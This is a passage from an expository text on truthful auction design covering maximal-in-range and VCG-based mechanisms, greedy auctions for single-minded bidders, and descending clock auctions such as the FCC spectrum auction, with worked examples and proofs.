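A better range can achieve much more. Dobzinski and Nisan (2014), in *Mechanisms for Multi-Unit Auctions*, consider $m$ identical units and $n$ bidders, where extra units never lower a bidder's value. They want the running time to be polynomial in the number of digits of $m$, so that the auction can handle very large quantities. They divide the units into $n^2$ equal blocks, plus one smaller lot if there is a remainder, and restrict the range to allocations of whole blocks.

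With a million units and 10 bidders, there are 100 blocks of 10,000 units. Each bidder states 100 values instead of a million. Let $M(i,q)$ be the highest total value that the first $i$ bidders can get from at most $q$ blocks, and let $b$ be the size of a block. The auctioneer fills in a table with the rule

$$M(i,q)=\max_{0\le q'\le q}\ \big[\,v_i(q'b)+M(i-1,\,q-q')\,\big],$$

which tries every number of blocks $q'$ for bidder $i$ and looks up the best use of the rest among the earlier bidders. (A second table of the same kind keeps track of the remainder.) This takes at most about $n^5$ steps, or 100,000 for 10 bidders.

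The best allocation of whole blocks achieves at least 50% of the unrestricted optimum. The proof starts with the bidder who gets the most units in the optimum. With a million units and 10 bidders, this bidder gets at least 100,000.

- If this bidder accounts for at least half of the optimal welfare, giving it all the blocks achieves 50%.
- Otherwise, the other nine account for more than half. Take away the largest bidder's units and round up each of the other nine to whole blocks. The rounding requires fewer than 90,000 extra units, and at least 100,000 are free. None of the nine loses anything, so this also achieves 50%.

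Both allocations are in the range, and the auctioneer picks the best one there.

No deterministic maximal-in-range mechanism can guarantee more than 50% without far more communication. Nisan and Segal showed that finding the exact optimum for two bidders requires on the order of $m$ bits. A mechanism that uses fewer must therefore leave out of its range at least one way of dividing all the units, say $s$ for one bidder and $m-s$ for the other. If the first bidder has a value of 1 for $s$ units or more and 0 for fewer, and the second has a value of 1 for $m-s$ units or more and 0 for fewer, then the missing allocation is worth 2 and every other allocation is worth at most 1.

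This limit is less severe than it looks for a million units. A million bits is a small file, and an exact search unit by unit takes a few trillion steps, or about an hour on a fast machine. It is harder for each bidder to work out a million values. The limit becomes decisive when the quantities are much larger.

The guarantee improves if the valuations are restricted. For subadditive valuations, another range guarantees arbitrarily close to 75% of the optimum, and no maximal-in-range mechanism can beat 75% without communicating on the order of $m$ bits. If each bidder names at most $k$ quantities with a price for each, Dobzinski and Nisan guarantee $t/(t+1)$ of the optimum for any $t$. In their range, up to $t$ bidders get exactly the quantities they named and the others get whole blocks. The computation grows steeply with $t$. A 90% guarantee requires $t=9$, and with 20 bidders who each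 name 10 quantities, there are about 170 trillion combinations to try. Unless P = NP, no maximal-in-range mechanism can reach every accuracy $1-\varepsilon$ in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$.

Other kinds of deterministic mechanism might do better than 50% for general valuations. Dobzinski and Nisan cite a result that rules this out for two bidders if the auction always sells every unit. They did not know whether the result still holds without that condition.

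### Lotteries over allocations

Randomisation removes the 50% limit, but gives a weaker kind of truthfulness. *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski and Dughmi, 2009) fixes a range of lotteries over allocations. The auctioneer chooses the lottery with the highest expected welfare and charges VCG payments, so the proof above applies to expected profit. Such a mechanism is called *truthful in expectation*, because honesty maximises a bidder's average profit over the auctioneer's coin flips. A bidder who dislikes risk, or who finds out how the coins will land, may still want to lie. A *universally truthful* mechanism avoids this by picking at random among deterministic truthful mechanisms, so honesty is best however the coins land.

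Their auction of identical units guarantees a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the optimum in expectation, in time polynomial in $n$, $1/\varepsilon$ and the number of digits of $m$. In each lottery in the range, the auctioneer carries out one particular allocation with a probability between $1-\varepsilon$ and 1, and otherwise allocates nothing. The range has such a lottery for every possible allocation, including the optimal one, so the expected loss is at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the optimum.

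The probabilities make the search easy. They are slightly higher for "rounder" allocations, in which every bidder's quantity is a multiple of a higher power of 2. With a million units and a permitted loss of 1%, each doubling of that power raises the probability by about 0.05%. Suppose the best lottery gave some bidder many more units than it needed to come within 0.02% of its current value. The auctioneer could use the surplus to round the other quantities up to multiples of the next power of 2. This would lower the values by less than it raised the probability, so the original lottery could not have been the best. The auctioneer therefore only needs to check quantities close to the points where a bidder's value rises noticeably. To handle many bidders, the algorithm merges them in pairs and treats each pair as one bidder, whose value for a quantity is the most the two could get from sharing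 it.

Dobzinski and Dughmi also proved that the weaker notion of truthfulness helps in a variant of this auction. In that variant, universally truthful mechanisms cannot guarantee more than 50% without exponential communication, while a mechanism that is truthful in expectation can reach any accuracy.

### The Lavi–Swamy method

Dobzinski and Dughmi's construction works for identical units. Lavi and Swamy's earlier paper, *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanism Design via Linear Programming*, gives a general way to turn approximation algorithms into mechanisms that are truthful in expectation. The first step is to suppose that bidders can win fractions of bundles. Finding the best allocation is then a *linear program*, which means maximising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time.

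Suppose there are three items. Red wants *a* and *b* and values the pair at 10, Blue wants *b* and *c* and values them at 8, and Green wants *a* and *c* and values them at 6. Any two of them want a common item, so only one can win, and the best whole allocation is worth 10. If fractions are allowed, each bidder can have half of its bundle, for a total of 5 + 4 + 3 = 12. The *integrality gap* is the largest possible ratio between the best fractional total and the best whole one, over all values the bidders might have. For these three bundles it is 1.5, which occurs when all three values are equal. The method then has four steps:

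1. Compute the VCG prices for the fractional allocation. Without Red, the others would get 8, and with Red they get 4 + 3 = 7, so Red's price is 1. By the same calculation, Blue's is 2 and Green's is 1.
2. Divide the allocation and the prices by the integrality gap. Each bidder now has a third of its bundle.
3. Express these fractions as a lottery over whole allocations. Here, each bidder wins its whole bundle with probability 1/3.
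4. Charge winners enough for the average payment to equal the price from step 2. Red owes 2/3 on average and wins a third of the time, so Red pays 2 after winning. Blue pays 4 and Green pays 2.

The fractional auction is truthful because it finds the exact optimum. Dividing everything by a constant does not change which report is best, and neither does replacing the fractions with a lottery that has the same average values and payments. After the division, such a lottery always exists. Finding it requires an algorithm that, for any values, returns a whole allocation worth at least the fractional optimum divided by the gap. *Mechanism Design via Dantzig-Wolfe Decomposition* (2015) calls this an integrality-gap verifier. Many existing approximation algorithms qualify.

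The expected welfare in the example is 8, which is 80% of the true optimum and exactly the fractional optimum divided by 1.5. A serious drawback of this method is that it always achieves exactly the guaranteed share of the fractional optimum, whereas most approximation guarantees are lower bounds that a mechanism usually exceeds. If Red's value were 20, the fractional optimum would give Red the whole bundle, but the mechanism would still divide that allocation by 1.5, so a third of the time nobody would get anything.

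The loss depends on the integrality gap. For general combinatorial auctions the gap is of order $\sqrt m$, so with 100 items the auction would realise about a tenth of the fractional optimum. This matches the best guarantee any polynomial-time algorithm can give for general valuations, truthful or not. It was also the first truthful guarantee for general combinatorial auctions with bidders who are not single-minded. If the seller has enough copies of each item (on the order of $\log m$), the gap is close to 1 and almost nothing is lost. For identical units the gap is 2, so the method cannot beat 50%. For subadditive bidders, according to *Truthfulness via Proxies* (2010), the method guarantees only a share of order $1/\sqrt m$, although algorithms that ignore incentives reach 50%.

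Finding the lottery is slow in practice. Kraft, Fadaei and Bichler (2014) point out in *Fast Convex Decomposition for Truthful Social Welfare Approximation* that the original version relies on the ellipsoid method, a linear programming algorithm notorious for its poor performance. They replace it with a procedure that gives up a further factor of $1+\varepsilon$. *Towards More Practical Linear Programming-based Techniques for Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2014) describes another replacement, which lowers the guarantee by a factor of $1+4\varepsilon$. If the fractional solution has 100 non-zero entries and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, that version may have to run the approximation algorithm 4.6 million times. With $\varepsilon$ at 10%, it needs at most about 46,000 runs, but the guarantee falls by a factor of 1.4.

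### 63% for coverage valuations

Algorithms based on linear programming usually solve the fractional problem and then randomly round the solution to a whole allocation. Most of them are not truthful even in expectation, because the best fractional solution may not round to the best result. A bidder can then gain by misreporting its values so that the auctioneer chooses a different fractional solution. Lavi and Swamy avoid this with a rounding method that, in expectation, preserves every fraction scaled down by the same constant factor, but few problems allow this without a large loss.

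In *From Convex Optimization to Randomized Mechanisms*, Dughmi, Roughgarden and Yan (2011) instead have the auctioneer fix a rounding procedure in advance, then search for the fractional solution with the highest expected welfare after rounding. The possible results of the rounding form a fixed range of lotteries, so the mechanism is truthful in expectation. The difficulty is finding a rounding procedure for which this search is feasible.

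They found one for *coverage valuations*. Suppose that the items are billboards and that a bundle is worth the number of different people who see at least one of them. If the fractional solution assigns a share $x_j$ of billboard $j$ to a bidder, the rounding gives the bidder that billboard with probability $1-e^{-x_j}$. A given person then sees at least one of the bidder's billboards with probability

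$$1-e^{-\sum_j x_j},$$

where the sum runs over the billboards that this person passes. This function is concave, meaning that extra shares add less and less. Expected welfare is a sum of such functions, and standard methods can maximise a concave function efficiently.

If the fractional solution is the optimal whole allocation, anyone who passes at least one of a bidder's billboards in that allocation still sees one after rounding with probability at least $1-1/e$, or 63%, by the same formula. The mechanism chooses the best fractional solution, so it achieves at least 63% of the optimum in expectation. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless P = NP, even if the auctioneer already knows all the valuations. Requiring truthfulness in expectation therefore does not lower the best possible worst-case guarantee here.

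The result extends to a larger class that contains most standard examples of submodular valuations, but not all of them. Each bidder must state the exact expected value of a random bundle, which is easy when the bidder can list who sees which billboard. Otherwise bidders could estimate it by sampling, but Dughmi and colleagues could not show that the mechanism remains exactly truthful with even small sampling errors.

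### The exact trade-off for different items

Maximal-in-range mechanisms have much weaker guarantees in deterministic auctions of many different items, but they are still the best known deterministic truthful mechanisms that use a polynomial amount of communication. Qiu and Weinberg (2024) showed in *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees* that, with general valuations over $m$ items and $2^\gamma$ bits of communication, the best approximation factor these mechanisms can guarantee is of order $m/\gamma$.

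Their mechanism builds on an older idea of dividing the items into $\gamma$ chunks and selling only whole chunks. A bidder then has only $2^\gamma$ bundles to value, but the guarantee is a factor of order $m/\sqrt\gamma$. Qiu and Weinberg fix a long list of different divisions in advance, and the auctioneer uses whichever gives the best result. The list has to be long enough that, for any small set of items, at least one division puts each item in a different chunk. A random division into 10 chunks separates 10 given items about once in 2,800 tries, so a list of moderate length can cover a great many sets.

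The proof resembles the one for identical units. A bidder is large if it gets more than $2\gamma$ items in the optimum. There are fewer than $m/(2\gamma)$ large bidders, so giving everything to the one with the highest value achieves at least a share $2\gamma/m$ of their combined value. The other, small bidders can be sorted into at most $m/(2\gamma)$ groups, each getting at most $4\gamma$ items in total in the optimum. For each group, some division on the list puts each of the group's items in a separate chunk, so the auctioneer can give everyone in the group what they get in the optimum. Doing this for the best group achieves at least a share $2\gamma/m$ of the small bidders' combined value. Either the large or the small bidders account for at least half of the optimal value, so the mechanism guarantees at least a share $\gamma/m$ of it.

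For subadditive valuations, a more elaborate version improves the factor to order $\sqrt{m/\gamma}$, and Qiu and Weinberg proved that this is close to the best possible. With 1,000 items, and ignoring constants, the formulas give:

| Communication | General valuations | Subadditive valuations |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand bits ($\gamma=10$) | 1% | 10% |
| A million bits ($\gamma=20$) | 2% | 14% |
| A billion bits ($\gamma=30$) | 3% | 17% |
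| A trillion bits ($\gamma=40$) | 4% | 20% |

For general valuations, doubling the guaranteed share means squaring the communication. Without requiring truthfulness, polynomial communication is enough to guarantee a share of order $1/\sqrt m$ (about 3% here) for general valuations and 50% for subadditive ones.

Choosing a better range cannot avoid this, because optimizing over any range that always contains a good allocation requires solving a hard problem. Mossel, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2009) showed this for two bidders in *VC v. VCG*. If a range comes close enough to every possible division of the items between them, it includes every possible division of some sizeable subset of the items. The mechanism must therefore solve a smaller auction exactly, which can be NP-hard even if the valuations have short descriptions. Qiu and Weinberg use a related argument for communication. Qiu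 (2026), in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, has since proved that the $m/\gamma$ limit applies to all deterministic dominant-strategy mechanisms for general valuations.

The table omits large constants. For the proof to guarantee exactly 1% with 1,000 items, the list must separate every set of 40 items, which takes more than $10^{15}$ divisions. With at most 100 bidders, the auctioneer can guarantee the same 1% by selling everything as a single lot, and each bidder reports only one number.

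## Greedy auctions for bidders who each want one thing

Maximal-in-range mechanisms keep the VCG payments and rule out most outcomes. If each bidder wants only one thing, an auctioneer can instead choose the winners with a fast approximation algorithm and replace the VCG payments. The algorithm must meet only one condition, which many simple algorithms satisfy.

### Monotone rules and critical payments

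Suppose the auctioneer knows what each bidder wants, but only the bidder knows how much it is worth to them. An *allocation rule* determines the winners from the bids. It is *monotone* if a winner who raises its bid still wins when the other bids stay the same. Under a monotone rule, the other bids set a threshold $c$ for each bidder, who wins with any bid above $c$ and loses with any bid below it. Winners pay this threshold, called the *critical payment*, and losers pay nothing.

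Every monotone rule with these payments is dominant-strategy truthful, by the same argument as for the second-price auction, with $c$ in place of the highest rival bid. A bidder who values winning at more than $c$ wins by bidding honestly and pays $c$, the same price it would pay with any other winning bid. A bidder who values winning at $c$ or less can't gain by winning, because it would have to pay at least as much as winning is worth to it. This argument holds even if the winners aren't the best possible set, so the auctioneer doesn't have to find the optimum.

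No payments can make a non-monotone rule truthful. Suppose a bidder wins with a bid of 10 but loses with a bid of 12. The price of winning cannot depend on the bidder's own bid, since the bidder would then choose the winning bid with the lowest price. A bidder who values the item at 10 will bid honestly only if the price is at most 10, and one who values it at 12 only if the price is at least 12, so no single price works for both.

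Single-minded bidders in a combinatorial auction could also lie about which bundle they want. Lehmann and colleagues therefore require that a winning bidder would still win if it bid the same amount for fewer of those items. Asking for extra items then never lowers the critical payment, and leaving out an item the bidder needs makes winning worthless.

### The square-root rule

Their greedy auction for $m$ different items works as follows:

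1. Give each bid a score, which is the amount divided by the square root of the number of items in the bundle.
2. Go through the bids from the highest score to the lowest, and accept each one whose items are all still free.
3. For each winner, find the first rejected bid that the auctioneer would have accepted if the winner had not taken part. The winner pays the amount that would have given it the same score as that bid, or nothing if there is no such bid.

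The rule is monotone because offering more money or asking for fewer items moves a bid up the list, so it is considered when fewer items have been taken.

| Bidder | Items wanted | Bid | Score | Result | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 6 | 6 | Wins | 5 |
| Blue | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10 | 5 | Loses | 0 |
| Green | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 8 | 4 | Wins | 6 |
| Yellow | 8 | 3 | 3 | Loses | 0 |

Red needs a score of 5 to stay ahead of Blue, so Red pays 5. Green needs a score of 3 to stay ahead of Yellow, so Green pays $3 \times \sqrt{4} = 6$. The allocation is worth 14, or 78% of the 18 that would come from choosing Blue and Green.

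The greedy auction collects 11 here, while VCG would collect 9. The greedy auction can also collect less than VCG. In an example from Lehmann and colleagues, Red bids 20 for *a*, Green bids 15 for *b*, and Blue bids 20 for the pair. Red and Green win and pay nothing, because if either of them withdrew, the other would still block Blue. VCG would choose the same winners but charge Red 5.

The auction guarantees at least $1/\sqrt m$ of the optimal welfare. To prove this, match each winner $j$ in the optimal allocation with a greedy winner $i$ that blocked it, or with itself if it also won in the greedy auction. Write $S_i$ for the bundle that $i$ wants, $v_i$ for its value, and $O_i$ for the set of optimal winners matched with $i$. The auctioneer considered $i$ no later than $j$, so $j$'s score is no higher than $i$'s, and $v_j \le v_i \sqrt{|S_j|}/\sqrt{|S_i|}$. Adding these up gives

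$$\sum_{j\in O_i} v_j \;\le\; \frac{v_i}{\sqrt{|S_i|}}\sum_{j\in O_i}\sqrt{|S_j|} \;\le\; \frac{v_i}{\sqrt{|S_i|}}\sqrt{|O_i|}\sqrt{\sum_{j\in O_i}|S_j|} \;\le\; v_i\sqrt m .$$

The middle step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The last step holds because optimal winners never share an item. Their bundles therefore contain at most $m$ items in total, and each bidder in $O_i$ overlaps with $i$ on a different item, so $O_i$ has at most $|S_i|$ bidders. Summing over the greedy winners shows that the optimum is at most $\sqrt m$ times the greedy total.

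The square root is a compromise between two bad rankings. Suppose there are 100 items. If the auctioneer ranks bids by amount, one bid of 1.01 for everything beats a hundred bids of 1, each for a different item, and the auction achieves about 1% of the optimum. If the auctioneer ranks them by amount per item, a bid of 1.01 for one item beats a bid of 100 for everything, and the auction again achieves about 1%. The square-root rule chooses the better outcome in both cases. In its worst case, a bid of 1.01 for one item beats a bid of 10 for all 100, and the auction achieves about 10%.

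No polynomial-time algorithm is likely to guarantee much more. The reduction described earlier turns the search for a large group of mutual friends among $n$ users into an auction with at most $n^2/2$ items, so $\sqrt m$ is less than $n$. Johan Håstad proved that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a group within a factor of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the largest unless NP = ZPP. That would mean every problem in NP has a randomised algorithm that never errs and is fast on average, which few specialists believe. An auction algorithm with a factor of $m^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ would find such groups. Håstad's limit applies even if the auctioneer already knows every value, so requiring truthfulness makes essentially no difference to the worst-case guarantee for single-minded bidders.

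Computing the winners and all the payments takes at most on the order of $n^2$ steps, or about a million for 1,000 bidders.

### Sharing a limited capacity

Conflicts over particular items cause the $\sqrt m$ loss. The loss is much smaller when bidders share a capacity, such as bandwidth, and do not care which part of it they get. If the auctioneer knows how much each bidder needs, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen suggest ranking the bidders by bid per unit and accepting them from the top until the next one does not fit. The auctioneer then compares the total of the accepted bids with the highest single bid, chooses whichever is larger, and charges critical payments. With a capacity of 100 units, this could give:

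| Bidder | Units needed | Bid | Bid per unit | Result | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 40 | 80 | 2.0 | Wins | 48 |
| Blue | 30 | 45 | 1.5 | Wins | 36 |
| Green | 50 | 60 | 1.2 | Loses | 0 |
| Yellow | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | Loses | 0 |

Red and Blue together bid 125, more than the highest single bid of 80. If either had offered less than 1.2 per unit, Green would have come first and left too little room, so each pays 1.2 per unit.

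The rule is monotone, meaning that a winner who raises its bid still wins. A winner in the accepted group stays there, and the group's total rises by at least as much as the highest single bid can. A bidder who wins as the highest single bidder remains the highest. If moving up the list brings it into the group, it wins whether the rule picks the group or the highest single bidder. Otherwise the group is no larger than before, so the single bid still beats the group's total.

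The optimum in this example is 145, because Yellow would fit alongside Red and Blue, and the auction achieves 86% of that. *Truthful Mechanisms via Greedy Iterative Packing* (Chekuri and Gamzu, 2009) describes a variant by Ahuva Mu'alem and Noam Nisan that skips bidders who do not fit and continues down the list. It also makes a second list, ranked by total bid, and keeps the better of the two results. The variant is still monotone, and here it finds the optimum.

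Both versions guarantee at least 50% of the optimal value. Suppose the auctioneer accepts the first $i$ bidders and the next one does not fit. These $i+1$ bidders offer the most per unit and together need more than the whole capacity, so their total value is at least the optimum. Therefore either the first $i$ bidders contribute at least half the optimum, or the next bidder's bid alone is at least half, and so is the highest single bid.

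The loss can be as large as the guarantee allows. Suppose the capacity is 100, one bidder needs 51 units and bids 52, and two others each need 50 units and bid 50. The first bidder offers slightly more per unit and also makes the highest single bid, so it wins alone with 52, while the other two together would have been worth 100. If the first bidder instead needs 50.1 units and bids 50.2, the auction's share of the best possible value falls from 52% to 50.2%, and it can come as close to 50% as one likes.

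This case needs a bidder who takes up half the capacity. Let $W$ be the capacity, $s$ the part of it that the accepted bidders use, $V$ their total value, and $d$ the bid per unit of the first bidder who does not fit. No allocation can do better than filling the remaining space at the rate $d$, and the accepted bidders offer at least $d$ per unit on average, so

$$\text{optimum} \;\le\; V + d\,(W-s) \;\le\; V + \frac{V}{s}(W-s) \;=\; V\,\frac{W}{s}.$$

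If no bidder needs more than 5% of the capacity, the auctioneer stops only when more than 95% of it is full. Then $s/W$ is above 95%, so the loss is less than 5%.

### From 50% to 99%

The approximation scheme described earlier can reach any accuracy, but it is not monotone. *Complex-Demand Knapsack Problems and Incentives in AC Power Systems* (2012) points out that this is because the scheme's rounding unit depends on the highest bid.

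In a coarse version of the scheme, which rounds every bid down to a multiple of a tenth of the highest bid, a bidder can lose by raising its bid. Suppose there is room either for Red and three small bidders or for two medium-sized ones. Red bids 100, the small bidders bid 10 each and the medium ones bid 66 each. The rounding unit is 10, so Red's group counts as 130 and the medium bidders as 120, and Red wins. If Red raises its bid to 110, the unit becomes 11. The three small bids now round down to zero, so Red's group counts as 110. The medium bids are exact multiples of 11, so they count in full as 132, and Red loses.

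Briest, Krysta and Vöcking solve this in *Approximation techniques for utilitarian mechanism design* (2011) by using rounding units that do not depend on the bids. For a permitted loss of $\varepsilon$ and $n$ bidders, the method is:

1. For each whole number $k$, reduce any bid above $2^{k+1}$ to $2^{k+1}$, then round all bids down to multiples of $\varepsilon 2^k/n$.
2. Find the best set of winners for each $k$ according to the rounded bids.
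3. Choose the set with the highest rounded total over all values of $k$.

When a winner raises its bid, the rounded total of every set that includes the winner rises or stays the same, whatever $k$ is, and the totals of all other sets don't change. A set that includes the winner therefore remains the best, so the rule is monotone.

The loss is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, as in the original scheme. If the highest bid $B$ lies between $2^k$ and $2^{k+1}$, rounding for that $k$ lowers any set's total value by at most $\varepsilon 2^k$, which is at most $\varepsilon B$. Comparing several values of $k$ can only raise the rounded total, and a set's true value is never below its rounded total.

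Only a few values of $k$ matter, at most eight for 100 bidders. Larger values only round more coarsely, and with much smaller ones the cap on each bid keeps the total below $B$. With a permitted loss of 1%, checking them all takes up to 1.6 billion steps, compared with 100 million for the scheme that is not truthful. To find the payments, the auctioneer must also repeat the calculation once for each winner, leaving that winner out. If 50 bidders win, that adds about 80 billion steps, or over a minute on a fast machine. With 1,000 bidders and 500 winners, it would take more than a week, while the greedy auction would need about a million steps.

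With so many bidders, the extra accuracy may add little, because the greedy auction also guarantees 99% if no bidder needs more than 1% of the capacity. The scheme is most useful when a few bidders each need a large share of the capacity.

Briest and colleagues' method also works for scheduling jobs with deadlines and for other problems that have an exact algorithm that is fast when all the bids are small whole numbers. *A Truthful FPTAS Mechanism for Emergency Demand Response in Colocation Data Centers* (2019) adapts it to an auction that pays a data centre's tenants to cut their power use.

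Combining monotone algorithms can produce one that is not monotone. Chekuri and Gamzu show this with an auctioneer who uses Mu'alem and Nisan's greedy rule to fill two separate capacities of 100 units each, one after the other. Two bidders need 50 units each and bid 110 each, one needs 75 and bids 150, one needs 25 and bids 50, and two need all 100 and bid 190 each. The two bids of 110 fill the first capacity, and the bids of 150 and 50 fill the second. If the smallest bidder raises its bid from 50 to 60, it moves to the top of the list for the first capacity. Only one bid of 110 then fits beside it, for a total of 170, so the auctioneer accepts a single bid of 190 instead. The same happens with the second capacity, so the smallest bidder loses.

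The smallest bidder could not win a place in the first capacity with either bid, but raising its bid changed which bidders did. Chekuri and Gamzu prove that filling capacities one after another stays monotone if a loser who raises its bid either becomes a winner or changes nothing. Using an algorithm with this property, they guarantee almost 50% of the optimum for any number of capacities.

### Simulated auctions

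In practice, greedy auctions may do much better than their guarantees. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2012), in *Truthful Auction Mechanism for Heterogeneous Spectrum Allocation in Wireless Networks*, simulated a market in which a licence holder rents out idle radio channels by the hour. They took the idle times of three channels from five days of measurements in a television band in Guangdong, China, but used artificial bids. Each bidder wanted between half an hour and two hours of use within a window of two to four hours. In one scenario the requests were spread evenly over the day, and in the other 80% of them fell in a busy period.

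Huang and colleagues' auction ranks requests by bid per hour. A later request can displace accepted ones if its bid is more than a fixed multiple of their combined bids. They prove a guarantee of $1/(6+4\sqrt2)$, or 8.6% of the optimum, when the multiple is about 2.4. Their simulations used a multiple of 2, for which the same formula gives 8.3%. In those simulations, the auction always achieved more than 70% of the optimum, and close to 100% when there were few requests.

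They present the auction as truthful, but displacement makes the rule non-monotone. Suppose there is one channel, the multiple is 2, and four bidders want fixed hours:

| Bidder | Hours wanted | Bid | Bid per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 to 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Blue | 1 to 6 | 505 | 101 |
| Green | 0 to 3 | 306 | 102 |
| Yellow | 0 to 2 | 206 | 103 |

The auctioneer accepts Yellow first. Green's bid is less than twice Yellow's, so Green cannot displace Yellow. Blue's is more than twice Yellow's, so Blue displaces Yellow, and Red gets the free first hour. If Red bids 104, the auctioneer accepts Red first. Yellow cannot displace Red, but Green can, and Blue cannot displace Green. Red loses by bidding more, so no payments can make this auction truthful. The 70% figure therefore describes how well the rule allocates channels when bids are honest, which the auction does not ensure.

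Sun, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Spectrum Allocation Mechanisms in Wireless Networks with Performance Guarantee*, later studied the allocation rule without payments, using the same channel data. They proved different guarantees for three kinds of request:

| What a bidder asks for | Guaranteed share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| A total amount of time within a window, possibly in pieces | 8.6% | Above 70% |
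| One unbroken period within a window | 12.5% | Above 70% |
| Fixed hours, with distant bidders able to share a channel | 3.1% | Above 70% in almost all runs |

The guarantees differ by a factor of four but the measured shares are similar, so the guarantees are a poor guide to performance in this market. The simulated auctions had at most about 20 requests. The measured share was lower with more competition and levelled off as requests increased, but that does not show what would happen with thousands of bidders.

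Hossain and Ahmed (2026), in *XOR Bidding and Knapsack Formulations for HPC Network Resource Allocation*, use a simulation to compare a greedy auction with VCG. Scientists send data to a supercomputing centre over a shared link, and an auction every hour allocates the bandwidth. The greedy auction ranks requests by value per unit of bandwidth. Hossain and Ahmed generated a week of requests from the statistics of ten years of real transfer logs, assigned an artificial value to each request, and varied the load from 0.8 to 2 times the normal level.

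The two auctions achieved about the same total value, and the greedy auction's was often slightly higher. A greedy allocation cannot beat an exact optimum in a single auction with the same bids. Hossain and Ahmed suggest that their artificial values and the division into hourly auctions explain the result. Their VCG auction also rounds every request up and the capacity down, so it has slightly less capacity to allocate. They do not report either auction's share of the true optimum.

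Even VCG needed at most a few seconds per auction on an ordinary workstation, so the time the greedy auction saved mattered little here. The greedy auction also doesn't charge critical payments. Every winner pays the same rate per unit, the highest rate any rejected bidder offered. Suppose the capacity is 100, Red bids 120 for 60 units, Green bids 90 for 60 and Blue bids 40 for 40. Red wins, Green does not fit and Blue takes the remaining space. Green offered 1.5 per unit, so Blue has to pay 60 for units it values at 40.

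### Bidders who want more than one thing

A greedy auction can stop being truthful as soon as one bidder wants two different bundles. In an example from Lehmann and colleagues, Red bids 12 for item *a*. Green values *a* at 10, *b* at 10 and the pair at 30. To keep the numbers simple, assume the auctioneer ranks bids by amount per item. If Green bids honestly, it wins the pair and pays 24, which matches Red's 12 per item, for a profit of 6. If Green bids only 23 for the pair, Red ranks first and takes *a*. Green then gets *b* for nothing, for a profit of 10.

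Different payments would not help. Suppose Red bids 10 for *a*, and Green wants only *b* or the pair. The greedy rule gives Green the pair if Green bids more than 20 for it. Otherwise Red gets *a* and Green gets *b*. In a truthful auction, Green's prices cannot depend on its own bids, so the pair must cost a fixed amount $D$ more than *b* alone.

- If Green values *b* at 9 and the pair at 21, the rule gives it the pair. Green is willing to bid honestly only if the additional value of 12 is at least $D$.
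- If Green values *b* at 1 and the pair at 19, the rule gives it only *b*. Green is willing to bid honestly only if the additional value of 18 is at most $D$.

$D$ cannot be both at most 12 and at least 18. Lehmann and colleagues say that similar examples are easy to find for the square-root ranking.

In any truthful auction, the other bids set a price for each bundle, and each bidder must get the bundle it likes best at those prices. A bidder who wants only one thing just accepts or refuses one price, so monotonicity is enough. When a bidder values several bundles, its choice depends on the differences between their values, but a greedy rule scores each bid separately. There is a general condition for truthfulness, but Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen call it "quite inconvenient to work with" and say that designing auctions around it has had limited success.

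This makes a large difference even when the units are identical. When each bidder wants one fixed quantity, Briest and colleagues' auction is truthful and guarantees 99% of the optimum. When bidders have a different value for every quantity, *Multi-Unit Auctions* (2010) points out that an approximation scheme still exists but does not provide a truthful auction. The best guarantee known at the time for a deterministic truthful auction was 50%, from Dobzinski and Nisan's auction, which sells the units in blocks.

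## Descending clock auctions and the US broadcast spectrum auction

A sealed-bid greedy auction with critical payments is truthful, but bidders can only know this if they understand the payment rule and trust the auctioneer to follow it. A *descending clock auction* asks for much less. Milgrom and Segal developed its theory while advising the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which used one in 2016 and 2017 to buy broadcasting rights from television stations. The auctioneer is the buyer here, and the bidders are sellers:

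1. The auctioneer offers each seller a high opening price, which can differ from seller to seller.
2. In each round, the auctioneer lowers some of the prices and leaves the rest unchanged.
3. A seller whose price has fallen either accepts the new price or leaves for good without selling.
4. When the auctioneer stops lowering prices, it buys from every seller still in the auction, at the last price that seller accepted.

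Suppose three television stations, North, Centre and South, lie along a road, and only one channel is left for those that stay on air. North and South are far enough apart to share it, but Centre interferes with both. Staying on air is worth $10 million to North, $19 million to Centre and $3 million to South. Centre is harder to fit in, so the auctioneer always offers it twice what it offers each of the others.

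When the offers fall to just under 10 for North and South and 20 for Centre, North leaves. The channel no longer has room for Centre, so the auctioneer freezes Centre's price at 20. South's price keeps falling until South leaves at 3. The auctioneer then buys Centre for 20.

In effect, the auction halves Centre's value, ranks the stations from highest to lowest, and gives each a place on the channel if it fits: North (10) gets a place, Centre (9.5) does not fit, and South (3) gets a place. Giving a station a place means rejecting its offer to sell. Milgrom and Segal prove that every clock auction with honest bidders is a *greedy rejection* algorithm, which repeatedly rejects the least attractive remaining offer. The ranking may depend on a seller's own value and on the offers already rejected, but not on the values of the other sellers still in the auction, which the auctioneer does not yet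 know. Conversely, an auctioneer can turn any such ranking into a clock auction by always lowering the price of the seller whose offer would be least attractive if its value equalled its current price.

Here the auction took a station worth 19 off the air, when buying North and South instead would have removed only 13 in total. Replacing the doubling of Centre's price with any other fixed multiple would still lead to a mistake for some station values. North and South are complements for the buyer, because buying one is useful only if it also buys the other, and Milgrom and Segal show that a clock auction cannot always find the optimum in such cases. If no two of the three stations could share a channel, a clock auction that offered them all the same price would keep the most valuable one on air and pay exactly what VCG pays.

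### Why honest bidding is obviously best

An honest seller stays in while the price is at least its value and leaves once the price falls below it. Leaving earns Centre nothing at any price. While the offer to Centre is above 19, staying cannot lead to a loss because Centre can still leave later. Once the offer is below 19, staying can only lead to a sale at a loss or a later exit.

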